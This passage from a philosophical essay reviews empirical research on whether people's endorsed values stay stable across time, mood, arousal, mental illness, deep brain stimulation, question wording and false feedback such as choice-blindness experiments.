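The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg raised a subtler objection, which Psychological Statistics' *Reflecting on the end of history illusion illusion* (2013) explains with an example like this. Suppose Ruth scores 50 out of 100 on tradition and expects to change by 15 points in ten years, but doesn't know in which direction. If she has to give a single number, her best guess is 50, halfway between 35 and 65. The researchers would record that she expects no change, although she expects to change by 15 points. However, they also asked another 1,163 people how much they would change "as a person", without asking for a direction, and still found a gap. They didn't ask a similar question about values.

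Better data exist for life satisfaction, but two teams drew opposite conclusions from them. Both used an American survey in which people predicted their satisfaction ten years ahead and rated it again about nine years later. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, found that people changed more on average than they had predicted. Busseri and Harris (2020), in *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'*, confirmed this. On a scale from 0 to 10, people had predicted an average change of 0.82 points, and the actual average was 0.97. But only 36 percent of people had expected too little change, while 38 percent were accurate and 26 percent expected too much. Both results can be true if the people who underestimated the change underestimated it by a lot. Satisfaction isn't a value, so the claim that people underestimate how much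 their values will change remains plausible but not well supported.

### Whose endorsement counts

If Ruth endorsed her guilt at 25 and disowns it at 45, we have to decide which of her judgments to accept. The philosopher Derek Parfit described a similar case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman will inherit large estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke, and he makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he later asks her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should think of him as having ceased to exist.

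In middle age he does ask. Parfit thought the man's wife might reasonably believe that she had made her promise to the young man, and that the middle-aged man can't release her from it. This fits Parfit's wider view that a person's survival consists in psychological connections, such as memories, intentions and lasting traits of character, which can be stronger or weaker. If the older man has lost the ideals central to the younger man's life, the two are less closely connected.

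The nobleman may be exaggerating, though. His older self presumably remembers the promise, loves the same woman and has many of the same habits. If he has spent 20 years running farms and now has good reasons to think the plan would ruin the peasants, his later view seems to deserve more weight. If he has just grown fond of being rich, his earlier view seems to deserve more. The weight depends on his reasons, not on which view came first. But his younger and older selves may disagree about what counts as a good reason, and neither could then settle the matter without relying on his own standards. The German surveys only partly support his fear. People did become more attached to tradition and order with age, but they also came to care more about other people's welfare.

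Parfit's case makes change look like corruption, but some changes are among the best things that happen to people. L. A. Paul discussed such cases in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Her best-known example is having a first child, and her argument goes roughly as follows:

1. On the usual theory of rational choice, a person weighs up how good each outcome would be for her.
2. Someone who has never had a child can't know what having one would be like for her.
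3. Having a child may also change what she cares about, and so change how she would rate the outcomes.
4. She therefore can't make the choice in the usual way by imagining each future and asking which she prefers.

Paul suggested she could instead ask whether she wants to discover who she would become. Critics reply that she could rely on what parents like her report, or that people have children for reasons other than what it will feel like. Both replies have some force, but they help less with step 3. Paul also imagined someone deciding whether to become a vampire when all existing vampires say they are delighted. Their delight is no more reassuring than that of the altruist who was glad he had read the novel that made him an egoist.

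Before her son was born, Ruth might have said sincerely that she valued her independence above everything. Her love for him is now her most clearly endorsed motive. If the stability requirement meant that she had to endorse the same things all her life, it would exclude that love. So the requirement has to allow for changes this large, even when she couldn't have foreseen the reasons for them.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew proposed a compromise that takes a weighted average of a person's past, present and future preferences. As with Ruth's dissatisfaction scores for the AI assistant, someone has to choose the weights, and Ruth would probably have chosen different ones at 25 than at 45.

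## How mood, arousal and mental illness change what people endorse

People can also change their judgement of a motive within an hour and change it back by the next morning. Watson recognised this as a problem for his account of valuing. Some desires, he wrote, may "color" a person's evaluations, so that he is inclined to call their object good when and only when he has the desire. Someone who values dinner because she gets hungry still values it when she is full, whereas someone whose judgement has been coloured by a desire will tend to regret it when calm and want to guard against desires of that kind. Watson added that drink or drugs can affect judgement in the same way, even if no single desire is responsible.

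Gary Watson's "Free Agency" defines a person's values by what she would say in a calm moment, so judgements coloured by mood or arousal don't count. But the paper doesn't argue for preferring the calm moment, and that preference is less obviously right when an illness lasts for years.

Suppose Ruth decides on Friday morning not to smoke at a party that evening, and then smokes after two glasses of wine. The wine may have strengthened her craving without changing her view that she shouldn't smoke. Or it may have changed her judgement too, so that at ten o'clock she sincerely thought one cigarette was worth it. Or perhaps she craved and judged as she always does at parties, and was wrong that morning about what she would do. By Watson's test, only a change of judgement would move the boundary. The table gives invented answers on a scale from 0 to 10.

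| Question | Friday morning | At the party, if only the craving grew | At the party, if her judgement changed too |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much do you want a cigarette? | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| Is a cigarette tonight worth having? | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| How likely are you to smoke tonight? | 3 | 8 | 8 |

A researcher who left out the middle question would get the same answers in both cases. Ruth's morning forecast was also wrong in both cases, so a wrong forecast doesn't show that her endorsement changed.

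### Calm and aroused states

The economist George Loewenstein uses the term *hot–cold empathy gap* for people's failure to appreciate how a different state would affect them. Ariely and Loewenstein (2006) report in *The Heat of the Moment* that people who have just eaten are less likely than hungry people to choose a high-calorie snack for a fixed time in the future. They also describe a study in which heroin users valued an extra dose of an opioid to be received a week later. Those who had just had their maintenance dose valued it about half as highly as those still waiting for theirs. Both groups would wait a week for the extra dose, so the difference came from how they felt when they answered.

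Ariely and Loewenstein studied the effects of sexual arousal in 35 male students at the University of California, Berkeley. Each man took a laptop home and answered questions on it. Eleven men answered only when calm, twelve when aroused and then calm, and twelve when calm, aroused and calm again, with at least a day between sessions. The main results therefore compare calm and aroused answers from the same 24 men. In the aroused sessions, each man masturbated while looking at erotic photographs, and the program accepted answers only while he rated his arousal at 75 percent or more. Answers ran from 0 (no) through 50 (possibly) to 100 (yes).

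| Question, in shortened form | Calm | Aroused |
|---|---|---|
| Is the smell of cigarette smoke arousing? | 13 | 22 |
| Could you enjoy sex with someone you hated? | 53 | 77 |
| Would you falsely say "I love you" to get sex? | 30 | 51 |
| Would you keep trying after your date said no? | 20 | 45 |
| Would you always use a condom with a new partner whose history you didn't know? | 88 | 69 |
| Can a woman get pregnant even if the man withdraws? | 92 | 92 |
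| Is birth control the woman's responsibility? | 34 | 44 |

Arousal greatly changed what the men found attractive and what they thought they might do, while their knowledge of the risks hardly changed. But most of the questions about conduct were about what the men would do, and a man who admits that he might lie to get sex can still think that lying is wrong. Ariely and Loewenstein suspect that the aroused answers were the accurate ones and that the men had mispredicted themselves when calm, but they observed no behaviour and so couldn't check. The answers about attraction suggest a stronger drive. The question about responsibility for birth control was the closest to being about what anyone *ought* to do, and the increase there fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051). So the experiment is good evidence that arousal strengthens drives, decent evidence that calm men mispredict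 what they would do when aroused, and weak evidence that arousal changes what they endorse.

The men may also have been more candid when aroused. Ariely and Loewenstein reply that arousal should then have changed answers to embarrassing questions more than answers to innocent ones, and it didn't.

Later experiments broadly support the finding, though the effect may be smaller. Imhoff and Schmidt repeated the work in a laboratory and included women. They concluded that arousal made both sexes less inhibited, but only about sexual matters. *Love on the Brain*, a thesis that also tested men and women, found a weaker effect than the 2006 study did. Its physiological measurements of arousal didn't match what participants reported, which is a little worrying because the 2006 study relied on self-reports alone. Crosby et al. (2021) cite other studies in which aroused people were less inclined to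 use condoms, and one in which aroused men and women took more risks at blackjack. Most of these measures concern what people would do or risk, so they don't settle whether arousal changes what people think is right.

### Mood and moral judgement

Some mood experiments have measured moral judgement more directly. Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno (2006) showed 79 people either a comedy clip or a dull documentary, then asked whether it was appropriate to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. About a quarter of those who had watched the comedy said yes, compared with fewer than a tenth of the others, a difference of about seven people. Nina Strohminger and colleagues (2011) found that amusement made people more permissive about such acts, while the uplift of witnessing someone's goodness made them less permissive. If that is right, good moods do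 not all affect moral judgement in the same way.

Disgust has attracted far more research, and the results have held up badly. Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin (2015) combined 50 studies in which people felt disgusted for an irrelevant reason, such as a bad smell, while judging how wrong an act was. On average, disgust made judgements harsher by 0.11 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen disgusted person would judge more harshly than a randomly chosen control participant about 53 percent of the time. When Landy and Goodwin corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the effect disappeared.

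Eric Ghelfi and colleagues (2020) then repeated a well-known experiment in which 57 people drank something bitter, sweet or neutral before making moral judgements. Across 11 samples totalling 1,137 people, the drinks' overall effect on judgements was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. In one of their analyses, people judged more harshly after the bitter drink than after the neutral one, but not more harshly than after the sweet one.

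So a mild, passing feeling seems to change people's moral verdicts very little, if at all. That is some evidence that the boundary is stable, but it doesn't tell us much about severe states such as mania. Researchers can't ethically make healthy people manic to see what they would endorse, so most of the evidence about severe states comes from patients.

### A patient who had to choose between two states

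Deep brain stimulation, which delivers electric current through electrodes implanted in the brain, can relieve the tremor, stiffness and slowness of Parkinson's disease. *Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens, Visser-Vandewalle and colleagues, 2004) describes a 62-year-old Dutch man who had received it three years earlier. He had become manic, with chaotic behaviour, delusions of grandeur and serious debts, and a mood stabiliser hadn't helped. When doctors adjusted the stimulation, his insight and judgement came back, but he could no longer leave his bed.

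Some stimulator settings had once helped him move without disinhibiting him. That range narrowed as his disease progressed, until no setting gave him both reasonable movement and sound judgement (Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert, 2017, *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie*).

He could therefore live in a nursing home without stimulation, clear-headed but severely disabled, or on a chronic psychiatric ward with it, manic but able to move and look after himself fairly well. The doctors considered him competent to decide only when he wasn't receiving stimulation, so they followed the choice he made in that state. He chose the stimulation and the ward, and the psychiatric hospital admitted him under a legal commitment he had agreed to in advance.

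Richter (2026), in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, contrasts two philosophers' readings of this choice. Felicitas Kraemer suggested that the man may have felt authentic when stimulated and alienated when not. Walter Glannon saw a paradox in the man using his autonomy to make a decision that would take it away. Richter objects that Kraemer's reading is speculative without the man's own testimony.

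The choice alone doesn't show whether he endorsed anything about his manic state, because he could choose only between walking with mania and being unable to walk without it. He may have hated the grandiosity and put up with it so that he could walk. It would have been useful to ask whether he would take the movement without the mania, even though no setting could give him that. If he said yes, his case would resemble that of someone who accepts a drug's side effects. If he said that he would miss the mania, Kraemer's reading would be much more plausible.

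By choosing the device's setting, the doctors also partly chose which version of him would answer. They were surely right to ask him when he could understand and weigh his options. But competence in this sense is the ability to make a decision, and it doesn't follow that the values a patient has when competent are more truly his.

### Estrangement after brain stimulation

Most patients don't face anything like this choice, but some do feel that stimulation has changed who they are. For *I Miss Being Me* (2017), Gilbert, Goddard and colleagues interviewed 17 Australians with Parkinson's disease, eight of whom had felt estranged from themselves to some degree. Gilbert and colleagues call the estrangement *deteriorative* when patients feel that they have lost control of themselves, and *restorative* when patients recover abilities they had before the disease but may overestimate what they can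 do.

The interviews include several kinds of change. One woman set off on foot to reach her husband, who was several days' walk away. She knew that she wasn't herself and that this was because someone had turned up her stimulation that day. Her drive had grown, but she didn't endorse it. Another woman felt so strong that she tried to move a pool table and ruptured a disc in her back. The stimulation seems to have given her a false belief about her strength, so her mistake was more like that of Railton's traveller, who craved milk.

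A third woman developed mania and attempted suicide. She said that since the operation she had been like somebody else she was watching, and her children told her they didn't recognise her. Yet one man said that stimulation had made him almost the person he was before, but that it also caused fits of emotion in which he felt he had lost his true self. The treatment had apparently restored some of what he identified with, while also causing emotions he didn't identify with.

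Gilbert and colleagues also report that patients who had felt more alienated by Parkinson's disease were more likely to feel estranged after surgery. None of the four patients who said the disease hadn't intruded on their lives felt estranged, compared with eight of the other 13. If the two things were unrelated, the probability that all four would fall among the nine without clear estrangement is

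C(9,4) / C(17,4) = 126 / 2,380 ≈ 0.05,

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. This is suggestive, but hardly the "strong correlation" that they describe, particularly since five of the nine gave answers too unclear to classify. The patients also described their earlier feelings from memory. Thomson, Segrave and colleagues (2020), in *He's Back so I'm Not Alone*, avoided that problem by following 11 patients and their caregivers prospectively.

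Other patients report little or no estrangement. In *Parkinson's Disease and Deep Brain Stimulation Have an Impact on My Life*, participants tended to feel more like themselves because they felt closer to who they were before the disease. One cheerfully called himself a cyborg and was surprised when his doctor corrected him. *Losing Meaning* notes that some patients insist they haven't changed, even though their families say they have.

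Researchers disagree about how concerned to be that deep brain stimulation changes personality. In 2018, Gilbert and two colleagues argued that ethicists had exaggerated the concern. By their count, 43 of 64 first-hand studies didn't support a direct effect of stimulation on personality, identity or related qualities. Critics replied that the count combined very different kinds of study without assessing their quality. Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, agreed that ethicists should match their claims to the evidence, but thought the concern should be reduced, not dismissed.

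Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021), in *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?*, found very little evidence that traits such as extraversion change. But most of the studies they reviewed were small, and only one was a randomised trial. The evidence on self-estrangement came from a few sets of interviews, in which some patients described improvement and others worsening. The literature remains more argument than data. Of the 77 publications covered by the 2025 review *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders*, 65 were opinion pieces, literature reviews and similar work, ten were interview studies and two reported quantitative data. In September 2026, Richter was still calling for studies that include patients' perspectives.

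The interviews and the trait studies are compatible. An average can stay the same while a few people change greatly in opposite directions, and a questionnaire about extraversion doesn't measure whether somebody endorses her new impulses. The interviews show that estrangement happens, but not how common it is or what causes it. Gilbert and colleagues themselves deny that stimulation alone is responsible, since patients' medication usually changes after surgery and the disease keeps progressing.

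### Anorexia and the real self

In anorexia nervosa, the change can be harder to separate from the person, because there is no device to turn down. Jacinta Tan, Tony Hope and Anne Stewart (2003) interviewed ten patients aged 13 to 21. Most did well on a standard test of competence, which checks whether patients can understand and reason about their treatment. But some cared more about being thin than about their health or even staying alive, which the test didn't measure. Some experienced anorexia as something separate that had taken them over. Others considered it part of who they were and thought they would be a different person without it.

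Tan and her colleagues suggested that values arising from a mental disorder are *pathological*, and that doctors may have reason not to treat them as the patient's own. This fits a patient whose longing to be thin begins with the illness and fades as she recovers. But it is hard to say what makes such a value pathological without just disapproving of it. A value can't be pathological just because it began with a particular event, since Ruth's love for her son began when he arrived.

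In a later study, *Anorexia Nervosa and the Language of Authenticity* (2011), Hope, Tan, Stewart and Ray Fitzpatrick interviewed 29 young women. Many of them distinguished a real self from an anorexic one, and often described a struggle between the two. Others didn't make this distinction, and some had changed their minds about whether the illness was part of them. A woman might at first see her dieting as her own achievement, and only later as an illness that controls her.

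These accounts are good evidence that patients find the distinction meaningful, but weaker evidence about where the boundary lies. Therapists often encourage patients to talk about anorexia as an outsider or an enemy, which may help them resist it. A patient who says "that's the anorexia talking" may therefore be repeating a technique she has learned. Equally, a patient who calls the illness part of herself may be expressing a belief that the illness caused.

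### Which state speaks for the person

When someone endorses different things in different states, one could look for a rule for choosing between the states. Suppose Ruth has been low for about three months every winter since she was 19, when she still believed in God. In those months she thinks she deserves to feel guilty about missing church. The rest of the year she thinks the guilt is irrational.

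Watson's preference for the calm state works well for the party, where Ruth would regret the cigarette the next morning. It doesn't help with her winters, because in January she is sad, not agitated. Patients with anorexia can also refuse food calmly. And a calm person may not understand the aroused state she is judging. Ariely and Loewenstein suggest that judges and jurors, who are usually unaroused, may punish sexual offenders too harshly because they underestimate how arousal would affect their own decisions. The influence of arousal wouldn't excuse the offence.

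One could give more weight to what a person endorses when she sees things most accurately, whether or not she is calm. Ruth's January judgement might then deserve extra weight if low moods made people more realistic. Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson reported in 1979 that mildly depressed students were better than others at judging how much control they had over a light, but Amelia Dev and colleagues (2022) failed to replicate the result. In any case, Ruth knows the same facts about her church all year, but she changes her mind about what they call for.

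Going by a person's *usual* state gives a clear answer for Ruth, who spends nine months of the year thinking her guilt is irrational. But a heavy drinker who is sober two days a week is usually drunk, and few people would treat his drunken judgements as the ones he endorses. The answer also depends on the period we choose. A woman of 20 who has had anorexia since she was 14 has been ill for all of the last five years but for only 30 percent of her life. If the Dutch patient stayed on his ward long enough, mania would become his usual state.

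A rule that favours the person before the illness fits Parkinson's patients who feel that stimulation has brought them back, and some people with long depressions. In *Personal and relational changes following deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant depression*, caregivers remembered independent, confident women who had become passive, and one patient said that depression had affected her ability to be a person at all. But the rule would count Ruth's guilt as endorsed, because at 18 she still believed and would have thought it right to feel guilty about missing church.

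The woman who developed anorexia at 14 has no adult self from before her illness to consult. Gilbert and colleagues' patients had their operations between six and 20 years after diagnosis, and they would have changed in that time even without the disease. One said that Parkinson's had let him contribute to society in ways he couldn't have otherwise, so going back to his earlier values might discard something he had good reason to keep. The rule also requires us to know what counts as an illness. The American Psychiatric Association classed homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973, and anyone relying on its list would have discounted many people's love for their partners.

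John Stuart Mill thought that the best judges of two pleasures are people who have experienced both. A similar test doesn't settle which of Ruth's states to trust, because she can remember both states while in either one. In March she remembers what January was like, and in December she remembers the summer, but what she endorses still differs between the two states. The Dutch patient could presumably also remember his manic periods when the stimulation was low, and being bedridden when it was high.

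Remembering a state may not tell a person much about how things looked while they were in it, either. In Ariely and Loewenstein's experiment, 12 of the men answered when calm, then aroused, then calm again. Their second set of calm answers was statistically indistinguishable from the first, although a test with only 12 men could easily have missed a modest change. In July, Ruth could try to imagine January so vividly that her January view of the guilt seemed convincing, but by then she might just be low again.

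People can also decide in advance which of their future states should have authority, as Odysseus did when he had his sailors tie him to the mast. The Dutch patient did something like the reverse when he chose, while clear-headed, to be manic. Richter thinks that advance instructions could help if a patient fell into an untreatable mania. But if only the patient's personality had changed, he thinks that removing the device would be too intrusive, even if the patient had requested it before the operation. Advance instructions may also depend on when they are written, since Ruth would probably write different ones about her guilt in January and in July. *Clarifying the Normative Significance of 'Personality Changes' Following Deep Brain Stimulation* warns that asking patients whether they like a change gives only a superficial idea of why it matters to them, so relying on the later person's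 approval isn't enough either.

Counting a motive as endorsed only if the person endorses it in every state might be the safest rule, but it would also exclude some mothers' love for their children. A mother with severe depression may feel nothing for her children for weeks and sincerely believe that she doesn't love them. Ruth's love for her son would still count, since she never doubts it, even in the winters when she has little energy for him.

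## How wording, order and false feedback change what people endorse

People can be calm and well and still give different answers to essentially the same question. One explanation is that they often have no preference ready when asked, so they construct one from whatever the question brings to mind.

Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published the classic evidence for this in 1971. They offered people pairs of gambles worth almost the same on average. In one pair, the safer gamble had a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1, while the riskier one had a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2. People often said they would rather play the safer gamble, but then demanded more money to sell the riskier one. In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 participants did this every time they had chosen the safer gamble. People seem to think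 about the odds when they choose a gamble and about the dollars when they price it.

Moral judgements can reverse in a similar way. *Moral preference reversals* reports six studies with 719 participants. When people judged one act at a time, they rated killing someone directly to save many others as worse than killing someone indirectly to save a few. When they judged the two acts side by side, they rated the indirect killing as worse.

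Ruth may form a view of her wish for admiration only when somebody asks about it. That doesn't by itself mean that there was no fact beforehand about whether she endorsed the wish, or that two fair ways of asking could lead her to opposite views. Someone who has never multiplied 17 by 24 has no stored answer, but will still get 408 however the question is worded. Whether either problem arises for Ruth depends on whether she would reach the same view by different routes.

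### Defending the opposite view

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces and then explain their choice. Sometimes the researchers first used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, participants failed to notice 87 percent of the swaps at the time. Some justified their choice by citing features that only the rejected face had. Johansson and Hall called this *choice blindness*.

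Few people have deep commitments about strangers' faces, but Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) used a similar trick on moral opinions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Of these participants, 81 rated abstract principles and 79 rated statements about issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether it was wrong to shelter immigrants whom the government had ordered to leave.

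The survey had two pages on a clipboard. On the first page, a lightly glued slip of paper covered some of the printed statements with versions that meant the opposite. When participants folded that page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck to a patch of stronger glue and stayed there. When they turned back, their ratings were beside the printed statements the slip had covered. Someone who had written 8 beside a statement that the government ought not to monitor e-mail on a large scale would find the 8 beside a statement that it ought to.

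The researchers asked participants to read aloud and explain three of their answers, two of which had been reversed. To prevent misunderstandings, the researchers also repeated each position back ("so you do agree that..."). The table leaves out answers at the neutral midpoint, since reversing the statement would not have changed the participant's position.

| Reversed answers | Abstract principles | Current issues |
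|---|---|---|
| Noticed on reading | 33.8% | 48.6% |
| Reported only afterwards | 10.6% | 1.4% |
| Never reported | 55.6% | 50.0% |

69 percent of participants missed at least one of their two reversals. Those who noticed a problem nearly always assumed that they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. Three raters judged which position each explanation supported, without knowing which explanations followed a reversal. All three agreed that 53 percent of the participants had argued against their original view at least once.

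People with stronger views on a statement were more likely to notice its reversal, with a correlation of 0.25 for principles and 0.45 for current issues. Participants still missed 31.4 percent of reversals when their original answer was at the very end of the scale. The correlations may also exaggerate how much a strong view helps people notice, because reversing a 9 turns it into a 1, while reversing a 6 only turns it into a 4. Hall and colleagues suggest that the link might disappear if every answer moved the same distance. People who said that their moral opinions were strong in general were no better at noticing reversals.

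### Whether the changes last

Because Hall and his colleagues explained the trick straight afterwards, they couldn't find out whether anyone's opinion had changed for long. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) tested this in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*. In two experiments, with 140 and 232 participants, people marked their opinions of Swedish policies on a tablet, on a scale from 0 to 100. The tablet then moved two of the answers to the other side of the midpoint. All participants had to confirm the answers they were shown, and half also had to give reasons for them. Participants accepted about half of the altered answers. They rated the same policies on paper a few minutes later and again after a week.

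Adding up the coefficients in the researchers' analysis of both experiments gives these average shifts towards the false answer, in points out of 100.

| | A few minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted it and only confirmed it | 19.6 | 10.5 |
| Accepted it and gave reasons | 30.3 | 20.2 |
| Corrected it and only confirmed the new answer | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Corrected it and gave reasons | 3.9 | 1.7 |

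A week later, people who had invented reasons for an opinion they had never expressed were still, on average, 20 points closer to it. By then, 41 percent of the accepted answers in the first experiment and 47 percent in the second were on the other side of the midpoint.

People chose which answers to correct, so comparing accepted answers with corrected ones isn't a fair test by itself. They had been less confident about the answers they accepted (56 out of 100 against 70 in the first experiment, and 58 against 77 in the second). But the tablet randomly selected which answers to alter, so comparing all the altered answers with the unaltered ones avoids this problem. The altered answers moved about 12 points further in both experiments, and after a week the difference was about 5 points in the first and 7 in the second. The effect is smaller in this comparison, but the trick clearly caused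 it.

Unaltered answers hardly moved on average. People's opinions can therefore be steady when nobody interferes with them and still change when somebody does.

The participants may have been wrong about what they thought, or their views may have changed without their noticing. If they were wrong, Ruth might have definite values but report them badly, whereas if their views changed, a trick that she would never accept as a reason can change what she endorses. The shifts after a week suggest that at least some of the participants' views changed.

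### Whether people fail to notice

Participants may sometimes notice an altered answer and keep quiet. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* reports that people's pupils widened when they saw a swapped choice, whether or not they mentioned it, and explains this by proposing that people detect the swaps but hesitate to report them. In three experiments described in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025), people reported more mismatches when the experimenter seemed unreliable. It is natural to doubt your memory when a competent-looking researcher shows you your own handwriting.

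*A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, carried out in Argentina, also suggests that people keep part of their original view. Participants were less confident in altered answers even when they hadn't noticed the change, and their voting intentions stayed the same.

This is a good reason not to treat the detection rates as a measure of how little people know about their own values. But reluctance to contradict a researcher is a less convincing explanation for what people wrote on a fresh form a week later. Some may have remembered what they had said and wanted to be consistent.

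Other studies have tried the method on opinions people might be expected to hold more firmly. During a Swedish election campaign, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, altered people's answers on issues that divided the two main coalitions, and participants detected no more than 22 percent of the changes. *Depolarizing American voters* found that false feedback could make Americans see themselves as more open to the rival candidate, at least for a moment. McKay, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *I once was blind*, used the technique to manipulate religious beliefs and attitudes in three studies. So the method isn't limited to trivial preferences, though a religious attitude on a questionnaire may matter much less to someone than the faith she has lived by for 40 years.

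### The effects of wording and order

Changing the wording of a question can change what people endorse, even without deception. In a 1981 study, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes to combat a disease expected to kill 600 people. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most people (72 percent) preferred the certain option, but only 22 percent preferred it when it was described as 400 people dying.

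*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 146 experiments of this general kind, with 49,564 participants. In experiments where different people saw each wording, the average effect was 0.50 standard deviations. But small studies with small effects seemed to be missing from the literature, and correcting for this reduced the estimate to 0.22. With an effect of 0.22, a randomly chosen person who saw the favourable wording would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person who saw the other wording about 56 percent of the time, compared with about 64 percent for an effect of 0.50.

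Training in philosophy doesn't seem to reduce the effect of wording. In *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. In their versions of the disease problem, 79 percent of the philosophers chose the gamble when the options were described as deaths, but only 32 percent when they were described as lives saved. Among the other participants, the figures were 83 and 43 percent.

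Some people may have a good reason to answer the two wordings differently. "200 people will be saved" could mean that *at least* 200 will be, and "400 people will die" that at least 400 will, in which case the wordings describe different prospects. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that this wouldn't explain why, when participants answered a second problem with the opposite wording, their answers were closer to their first answers. The second wording should have meant the same thing whether it came first or second.

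They also varied the order of two trolley cases: the familiar push from the footbridge, and one in which flipping a switch diverts a runaway boxcar from five people to one. Of the participants who judged the switch first, 24 percent rated the two acts as equally bad or good, compared with 45 percent of those who judged the push first. The order shifted judgements of the switch by a full point on a seven-point scale and judgements of the push by 0.3.

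Half the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering and consider other ways of describing the case. They took about twice as long as the others, but the effects of wording and order were no smaller. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion on the issue. Fifteen seconds is too short for idealised reflection, but these philosophers had presumably already reflected a lot before the survey.

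The philosophers' general principles moved less. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found in 2012 that the order of the cases affected whether philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect, which treats killing someone as a means as worse than killing someone as a side effect. They couldn't replicate this in 2015, when 59 percent accepted the doctrine after one order and 62 percent after the other. A general principle is closer to what Watson meant by a value than a verdict on a boxcar case is, so this result mildly supports the idea of a well-defined boundary. But whether the philosophers accepted another principle, about harming people face to face, did depend on which cases they had seen.

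### How many people change their answers

Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, argued that critics of moral intuitions had paid too little attention to how many people framing effects influence. In one study she reviewed, a man lies to sell a defective car. When the questions came in one order, 88 percent of participants thought this was worse if the buyer was a friend rather than a stranger, compared with 66 percent in the other order. Demaree-Cotton took the difference as a 22 percent chance that the order had determined a given person's answer. Averaging over the significant effects in the studies she reviewed, she concluded that about 80 percent of judgements would have been the same either way.

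McDonald and colleagues object that a difference between two groups doesn't tell us how many individuals would change their answers. Demaree-Cotton's figure is correct only if nobody moves against the trend. In the car study, 12 percent said no with one order and 34 percent said no with the other. If nobody would say no in both orders, 12 + 34 = 46 percent would have changed their answers, even though the group difference is only 22 points. So the true figure is between 22 and 46 percent, and we can't narrow it down from these data. Demaree-Cotton would leave out the disease problem because it asks for a choice and not a moral judgement, but the philosophers' answers to it imply that at least 47 percent would have changed.

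To find out whether framing changes a person's judgement, researchers have to present the same person with both framings. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong did this for four kinds of framing effect in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, and thought their results strengthened the case against relying on such judgements. Counting reversals may miss some of the effect because, as Andow points out in *Reliable but not home free?*, framing can change how strongly someone holds a judgement even when the judgement stays the same. These changes in strength matter for any test of endorsement that has to weigh one of Ruth's values against another.

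Still, many answers can depend on the wording even if most don't. If 80 percent of Ruth's five judgements about her motives were stable, one would depend on how somebody asked, and we wouldn't know which.

### Doris on self-knowledge

The philosopher John Doris thinks that results like these undermine the whole idea of governing oneself by reflection. In *Talking to Our Selves* (2015), he criticises the view, which he calls *reflectivism*, that people act as agents when accurate reflection on themselves guides what they do. His sceptical argument runs roughly as follows:

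1. What people do often has causes that they would not accept as reasons if they knew about them. Doris calls such causes *defeaters*.
2. People usually can't tell from the inside whether a defeater is at work, and they can give fluent explanations either way.
3. So they can rarely be confident that they are acting on values that reflection has revealed to them.

Later research has weakened some of the evidence for the first step. One of Doris's examples is a 2006 study in which people using a university coffee room paid nearly three times as much for their drinks when a picture of eyes hung above the price list. Stefanie Northover and colleagues (2017) combined many experiments with pictures of eyes and found no overall effect on generosity. The second step has better support from choice blindness experiments, in which people explained opinions they had never expressed about as fluently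 as their own.

Doris still thinks that people have values and can act on them. In his view, agency consists in expressing one's values, and people often work out what these are by talking to each other. Even a false account of oneself can help, because the person who gave it may then try to live up to it. More troublingly, Strandberg's participants who gave reasons for a false answer moved further towards it than those who didn't.

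His argument is mainly about access. Ruth could have a definite set of endorsed values and be unable to report them accurately, just as she could have a definite blood pressure without knowing it. That reply works for cares in Sripada's sense, which don't depend on what she thinks of them. It works much less well for Frankfurt's and Watson's tests, which define endorsement by her own second-order volitions and judgements, so if these change with the wording, what she endorses changes too.

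### Whether deep commitments are safe

The usual reply to Doris is that the experiments ask about matters on which people have no firm view. Hardly anybody has had to decide whether to divert a boxcar. Demaree-Cotton cites research outside morality in which framing effects shrank or disappeared when people held strong attitudes, such as those about abortion, or were asked about their own performance. The choice-blindness data also support this reply, since people were more likely to correct altered answers that they had given with confidence. The firmness of judgements about pushing someone to his death supports it too, as does the finding from long-term surveys that the values people rate as most important mostly change the least.

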